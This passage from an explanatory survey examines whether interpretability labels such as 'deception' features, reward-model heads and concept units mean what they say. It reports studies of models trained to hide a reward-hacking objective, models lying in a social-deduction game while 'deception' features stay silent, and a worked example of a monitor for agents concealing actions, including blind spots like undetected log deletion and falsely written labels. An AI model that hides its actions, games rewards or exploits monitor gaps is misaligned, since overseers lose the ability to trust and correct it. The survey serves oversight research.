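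*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure and several others to six models trained on hand-annotated concepts. The clearest case is PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. A classifier given the true concepts got about 12% of images right. The three models that rounded their concept scores got 9% to 10%, while the three that passed on unrounded scores got 71% to 75%. All six predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy. About 60 percentage points of the unrounded models' accuracy therefore came from something other than whether the named parts were present. The leakage measure alone can understate this problem, because it is calculated for one concept at a time and small leaks in 40 concepts can add up.

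Rounding almost eliminated the leakage, but the resulting model was right only 10% of the time, which is too low to be useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that confining a model to its named concepts can greatly reduce its accuracy. If the list of concepts is too short for the task, the designers have to add concepts, accept worse decisions or accept that the names explain only part of each decision.

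A concept can also have the wrong name without any leakage. Five of the six models identified the attributes of birds with 95% to 96% accuracy. But on artificial images in which one attribute of a species had been replaced by another, the six models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. They probably recognise the species and report the attributes that usually go with it. On ordinary photos, a unit that detects species with blue wings gives the same answers as one that detects blue wings.

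### Concepts without hand annotations

Annotating every photo is expensive, so some newer models use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to define their concepts or to supply the annotations. These models are then trained to match CLIP's output. If CLIP labels every photo of a jay as showing blue wings, a score for "blue wings" can match all of its annotations and still be wrong for photos where the wings are hidden.

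Models trained without hand-annotated concepts are harder to check because the leakage formula needs the true concepts. Alshami and colleagues tested five such models, including one that uses CLIP to train its concept detector. They checked whether the image regions behind each concept looked alike, and found little similarity in any of the models. They also measured whether each concept had a single meaning. Most concepts seemed to have several meanings when a vision-language model described the regions in words, but only one when another network compared the regions visually. The second result agrees better with earlier studies of human judgments. Neither measure tests whether a concept's name is correct.

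### Reward models with named parts

A reward model usually produces a single number. *ArmoRM*, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), first produces 19 scores for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. Each score comes from a linear probe, or head, fitted to ratings of that attribute. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a separate network then uses the prompt to set each score's weight, so the same head can matter a lot for one prompt and very little for another. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) avoids this by averaging five named scores, so each score's weight is always one fifth.

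Knowing how much a head contributes doesn't show that its name is right. The main published evidence for ArmoRM is that its total score picks the better response more often than the ordinary reward model it was built on, reaching 89.0 on a standard benchmark. This supports the total score, but published tests of whether individual heads match their names are hard to find.

The most obvious way for a head to go wrong is to measure general quality instead of the attribute it is named for. People who rate a response as honest tend to rate it as helpful and clear too. If honesty ratings correlate at 0.7 with overall quality, a head that measures only overall quality will also correlate at 0.7 with honesty ratings, and may look like a fairly good honesty head. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes in its theory that the combined attribute scores rise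 with overall preference. That is probably true, but it makes separate names for the heads harder to justify.

### Reward from labelled SAE features

SARM, a reward model by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, needs no ratings of separate attributes. It passes the activations at the end of a response through an SAE and computes

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i ,$$

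where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ a weight learned from people's preferences. GPT-4o writes the features' labels afterwards from texts that activate them. The formula shows exactly how much each feature adds to the reward, so the remaining question is whether its label describes when it fires.

The evidence on whether these features match their labels is thin. GPT-4o rated how consistent each feature's examples were, from 1 to 5, but it used the same examples to write the explanation, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the labels on new text. They print ten features with three examples each. One example for "ethical considerations" is a polite offer to answer further questions. A sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". A reader couldn't predict these examples from the labels, though neither case proves that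 a label is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also increased the weight of a feature related to safety. Rewards rose for good responses to safety questions and hardly changed on the rest of the data. Multiplying the weight by $k$ changes a response's reward by $(k-1)w_iz_i$, so this result shows which responses activate the feature and supports "related to safety" as a rough description. However, the rest of the data combined bad responses to safety questions with responses on every other subject, so a rise for only those bad responses could have gone unnoticed.

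SARM scored 73.6 on a reward-model benchmark, compared with 68.4 when the researchers replaced the trained SAE with a random layer. The trained SAE therefore helps the model judge responses, but the score does not depend on the features' labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not guarantee that features match concepts people care about.

A tester can compare an ArmoRM head with new ratings of the attribute it is named for, but SARM's labels have no such ratings to be checked against. Neither method guarantees that a unit responds only to the attribute in its name. One test is to change a correct date in a good answer to a wrong one. The factual accuracy score should fall, while the politeness and length scores should not change. Adding a paragraph of accurate but unnecessary detail should raise the length score and leave the accuracy score unchanged.

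## What an overseer can conclude from a label

An overseer of an AI system may know a feature only by its label, such as "deception". That label can be good enough for one use and useless for another. The overseer can look for leads by reading the texts on which the feature fires, set an alarm for whenever it fires, or take the fact that it never fired as evidence that the model never deceived anyone.

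A wrong lead wastes only the time it takes to check. A monitor with low precision wastes reviewers' time every day, and they may stop reading carefully after hundreds of false alarms. Low sensitivity leads to false reassurance, which can do the most harm because nobody looks any further.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model lied in a certain conversation, then checks a "deception" feature that fires on 5% of honest conversations. Write $p$ for the chance beforehand, $s$ for the sensitivity and $f$ for the false-positive rate. If the feature does not fire, the chance of a lie becomes

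$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)} .$$

| Sensitivity | Chance of a lie if the feature fires | Chance of a lie if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 20% |

The feature in the middle row doesn't fire on seven lies in ten, so an auditor learns very little when it stays inactive. When it does fire, the chance of a lie triples, which is a good reason to read the conversation.

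### An audit for a hidden objective

Some of the best evidence that features help with searching comes from a blind test by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the secret aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, even where users wouldn't want it. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it further, rewarding it for exploiting 47 of the errors and for hiding the reason. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

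Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model contained information about the invented errors.

| Team | Access | How it made the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data and SAEs | Inspected features that were active on a suspicious sentence | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model, training data and SAEs | Combined features with prompts that drew out odd behaviour | 31 |
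| 3 | Model and training data, no SAEs | Searched the data for names and phrases from training samples and the model's output | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not make it | Over 70 |

In team 1, one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features active on its final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher reached one that fired strongly on the invented documents. Only about one document in 10,000 was invented, so reading the data at random would have taken far longer.

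The feature was only a lead, which the successful teams confirmed by reading the documents, searching the training data for more of them and asking the model to list the errors. To pass, a team also had to explain the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and identify more than 90% of the errors. All three teams with access to the data passed.

The documents, rather than the wording of any label, settled the matter. A clumsy label on the feature would barely have hindered team 1 if the researcher had still opened the examples. The audit therefore supports using features to find texts worth reading, but it provides less evidence about short labels read on their own.

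### What the features added

Marks and colleagues later found an easier way to get team 1's result. They used a small open model to rank the training documents by how close they were in meaning to the researcher's sentence, and one of the invented documents came 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't reveal anything hidden in that model. The feature may likewise have been responding to the subject of AI behaviour rather than revealing something hidden.

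Features were more useful when the starting point was an example of the behaviour. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, the relevant features often fired on the transcript, but searching by meaning with that transcript usually failed to find the documents. Two of these features also fired in more than 90% of ordinary chats, on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues concluded that such tools can help in principle, but that more blind audits are needed to be confident. Their test was also easier than a real audit might be, because the secret was explicit in the training data and the teams' SAEs had trained on that data.

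Changing the features gave less clear results. The size of the effect usually made sense, but its direction was often wrong. For example, turning up some features for the invented errors made the model less likely to exploit those errors. Marks and colleagues also briefly tried steering with features related to honesty. This didn't help, but they did not study it closely enough to be sure.

A replication shows how a search by label could miss the important feature. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B in a similar way and examined it with an SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. They ranked features by total activation on the assistant's marker and looked at the top 20. One of these, feature 30277, fired where the model exploited the errors, for example by adding needless decimal places,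 recommending films or urging people to vote.

On ordinary chats in the original Llama, the same feature fired mainly on technical and scientific content, such as chemistry terms. A label written from those chats would probably be something like "technical content", and an overseer searching the labels for "reward" or "hidden aim" would miss it. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't already know what to look for.

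They also write that methods from the original audit informed later audits of production models. This is some evidence that the methods are useful in practice, but they included searching the data and questioning the model, so it doesn't show that labels contributed. Anthropic advises treating the text from natural language autoencoders as a source of hypotheses and checking them by other means, which fits how the successful teams used features.

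The forum post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* describes its feature labels as shorthand for correlations until someone steers or ablates the features. For example, it calls one feature "appreciative deflection" because the feature fires when a response praises a question and then avoids it. The post also reports that the difference between concealment and confession disappeared when the analysis included the whole conversation, which would matter to anyone planning to use these features as a monitor.

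### "Deception" features while a model lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with labels about deception fire when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the minority side and wins by being elected president. The model receives an invented record of five rounds, learns that it is the secret leader, and has to answer when other players ask which side it is on. All 38 models tested lied at least once. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, so the lying rates for individual models are unreliable.

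In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive in most of the lies. Of the features examined, only one, about secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. Those four labelled features were also inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier study in which GPT-4 concealed an insider trade. This is weaker evidence, because the Gemma model was processing another model's lie rather than producing its own.

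The labels may still be accurate for the texts they came from. A labelling model given passages about betrayal and political lies will write "deception", but a player who falsely says "I am a Liberal" is not talking about deception. A feature can respond to deception as a topic without responding to the act, and the label "deception" could describe either kind of feature. An overseer who wants reassurance cares only about the act, and these features would have falsely reassured them during most of the lies.

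DeLeeuw and colleagues next tried to stop the lying by steering more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, using tools from the company Goodfire. The model went on lying with "tactical deception and misdirection methods" at its lowest setting, and also at its highest. Steering a feature for bananas did remove talk of bananas, so the tool itself worked. The exceptions were odd:

- Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged the text.
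- Turning up "articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty confessions in the style of a public apology.
- Turning up "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie where it otherwise didn't.

A search for labels about lying would never have turned up the feature for articles and linking words. Still, these observations come from a small project that had no computing budget and reported the activations mostly in words rather than as rates. The prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the model may only have been following instructions, a problem Smith and colleagues warned about in tests of deception probes. If so, a feature that tracked the model's own intention to deceive might have been right not to fire. An overseer can't tell from the word "deception" whether the label covers playing a liar.

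The project had a more positive result with 149 variations on the insider-trading scenario, where patterns of activation across many features separated responses that made the trade from refusals. The features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". An order to buy shares contains quantities and a refusal generally doesn't, so the patterns may only reflect whether the response placed an order. Making the trade is also different from lying about it, so this result doesn't show that the patterns can detect lies.

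Steering has worked in some other cases. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a feature for secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet. When the feature was set to five times its usual maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. In another example, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude falsely claimed that it had. Turning up either a feature for openness and honesty or one for internal conflict made Claude admit that it still knew the word. These single examples show that such features can affect lying, but not how reliably.

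Researchers can instead reserve the name for features that change the behaviour, though its reliability then depends on how they define that change. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) calls a feature a "deception feature" only if steering it flips whether the model reveals a secret key, and 112 features met this test. But the test counts any response that doesn't reveal the key as deceptive, so a feature that merely garbles the output could qualify.

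### The same labels in a claim about consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) based a much larger conclusion on similar labels in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told models to keep focusing on their own attention, then asked about their experience. In seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 66% and 100% of responses contained a claim of some experience.

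To test whether such claims were role-play, the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with features labelled as deception or role-play, again using Goodfire's tools. In each trial they adjusted two to four features together, then asked "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" The model said yes in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified. Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying the role-play features should have produced more of them. They suggest that the models may be role-playing when they deny having experience.

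Berg and colleagues tested some other explanations. The same steering produced no claims of experience after prompts that did not ask the model to attend to itself, and it had little effect on the model's willingness to write violent or sexual content. So the features don't seem to switch off safety training in general. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the features track honesty.

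That last step is the weakest. The two scores compare suppression with amplification, so on their own they can't show that suppression made the model more truthful than it was without intervention. Amplification may have damaged its answers. Giving a common misconception also isn't the same as lying. Shkolnikov (2026) argues more generally in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that changing how truthful a model's output is doesn't show that the model had been choosing falsehoods to mislead anyone. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and then denies it, although nothing in it aims to deceive.

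A useful test for a "deception" feature is to compare its response to a false denial that lets the speaker keep a gain with its response to a false confession that gains the speaker nothing. If it responds equally to both, it doesn't distinguish falsehoods that benefit the speaker from those that don't, so "false statement" is a better label.

The game experiment gives a further reason for doubt, because suppressing the feature labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" did not stop the model lying about its role. Berg and colleagues also studied a feature with this label in the same model, and it is apparently the same feature. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since the game's prompt required the model to win while Berg and colleagues asked for honesty. But they make it hard to rely on suppressing this feature to get honest answers.

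The main text of the consciousness study also reports no comparison with random features at the same strength. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) argues for this kind of control.

A label can mislead an overseer about the direction of a feature's effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examined a feature in a small Qwen model that the researchers had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its strongest examples. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its responses to questions about its identity. Turning the feature far up reduced this to zero, whereas an overseer relying on the label would have expected an increase. At half that strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these responses were fully coherent.

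Two replies offer other explanations of the consciousness result. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate what models represent as true and found no reliable sign that models with up to 120 billion parameters believe they are sentient. It suggests that steering may change what the model represents as true as well as what it says, in which case suppressing the features would create a new belief rather than uncover a hidden one.

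*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) discusses the possibility, which Berg and colleagues acknowledge, that a model could describe experiences by continuing text the way people write about themselves, without representing this as pretence. Features for deception and role-play would then have nothing to detect, so their inactivity would not be evidence that the model is sincere.

Šekrst also traced where denials of consciousness come from in OLMo 2, a model with published training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for its main training text, and roughly 2,600 times per billion in the example dialogues used to train it as an assistant. The trained model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 responses when asked plainly, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. Šekrst concludes that neither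 the trained denials nor the claims are evidence about experience. The models in her study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the details may differ in larger ones.

Berg and colleagues found that steering has a large and consistent effect on what the model says. But this effect is evidence about sincerity only if the labels correctly describe what the features do, and the experiments don't establish that.

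### A monitor for concealed actions

Suppose a company's AI agents handle 200,000 conversations a day, and the company wants to catch agents that hide something they did. It has a monitor labelled "conceals an action from the user". In tests, the monitor fired on 40 of 50 conversations that contained concealment (a sensitivity of 0.8) and on 20 of 10,000 ordinary ones (a false-positive rate of 0.002). The company guesses that one conversation in 10,000 contains concealment, or 20 a day.

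The monitor will then catch 16 cases a day and miss 4. It will also raise about 400 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms will be real. At five minutes per alarm, reading them all takes about 35 hours of work a day. The company has one reviewer, who can read about 96 alarms in eight hours, so it considers either raising the threshold or having a language model screen the alarms first. Suppose the higher threshold lowers the sensitivity to 0.5 and the false-positive rate to 0.0004, and the screening model passes on 90% of real cases and 5% of false ones.

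| Option | Alarms to read | Real cases among them | Cases missed | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 416 | 16 | 4 | 35 |
| Higher threshold | 90 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Original threshold, then screening | 34 | 14 | 6 | 3 |

On these figures, the company should choose screening. The screening model will reject one or two real cases a day, so the reviewer can spend some of the remaining time on the alarms it rejected. Reading conversations that raised no alarm would be a poor way to look for misses, because only about one in 50,000 would contain concealment. To estimate the monitor's sensitivity, the company still needs conversations it already knows contain concealment.

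Fifty such conversations is a small sample, so detecting 40 of them is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.89, or roughly 2 to 7 missed cases a day. The 20 firings in 10,000 ordinary conversations are compatible with about 240 to 620 false alarms a day. The real sensitivity may also be lower if the company produced its test cases by telling a model to hide things, as Cooney and colleagues found when they moved deception probes from lies a model was prompted to tell to lies it was trained to tell.

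Now suppose the company updates its agents, has reviewers read every alarm for a week without screening, and finds no real case. If $n$ cases had occurred, the chance of missing all of them would be

$$(1-s)^n .$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8, the monitor would miss both of two cases only 4% of the time, so a week with no flags is good evidence that there was at most one. With a sensitivity of 0.1, it would miss all of 28 cases about 5% of the time, so there could have been 28 cases in a week with no flags.

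Even the better figure assumes that misses are independent. If the monitor never fires on some kind of concealment, such as deleting a log, agents could do it any number of times without raising an alarm. The company can therefore report only that it found no concealment of the kinds it tested.

### What to report beside a label

Another reader can't repeat this reasoning from the words "conceals an action from the user". They need the information in the right-hand column below, which continues the example with more invented results.

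| What to report | Entry for this monitor |
|---|---|
| Label and who wrote it | "Conceals an action from the user", written by a separate language model from activating examples |
| Date and versions | When the label was written and last tested, the model version, the layer and the feature's number |
| Test set | 50 conversations with concealment, none of them used to write the label, with the source of each |
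| Negatives | 10,000 ordinary conversations, plus 100 near misses such as agents properly keeping a password private |
| Both error rates | Missed 10 of 50; fired on 20 of 10,000 ordinary conversations and 15 of 100 near misses, at the stated threshold |
| Intervention result | Not tested |

The label's author matters because, as *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025) warns, a label written by a model under suspicion may be deliberately false.

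A label's date matters because the model can change while the label stays in the database. Feature 30277 fired mostly on technical content in the original Llama, but a label based on that behavior would not have described what the feature did after further training. The tools for running a feature can also become unavailable. Goodfire has deprecated its SAE interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, so anyone who wants to recheck the "deception" labels from the game or the consciousness study may need a different way to run those features.

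If the company only wants alarms, it can enter "not tested" for the intervention, since a feature can detect concealment without causing it. If it later wants to suppress the feature to make its agents more open, it should run the intervention test first.
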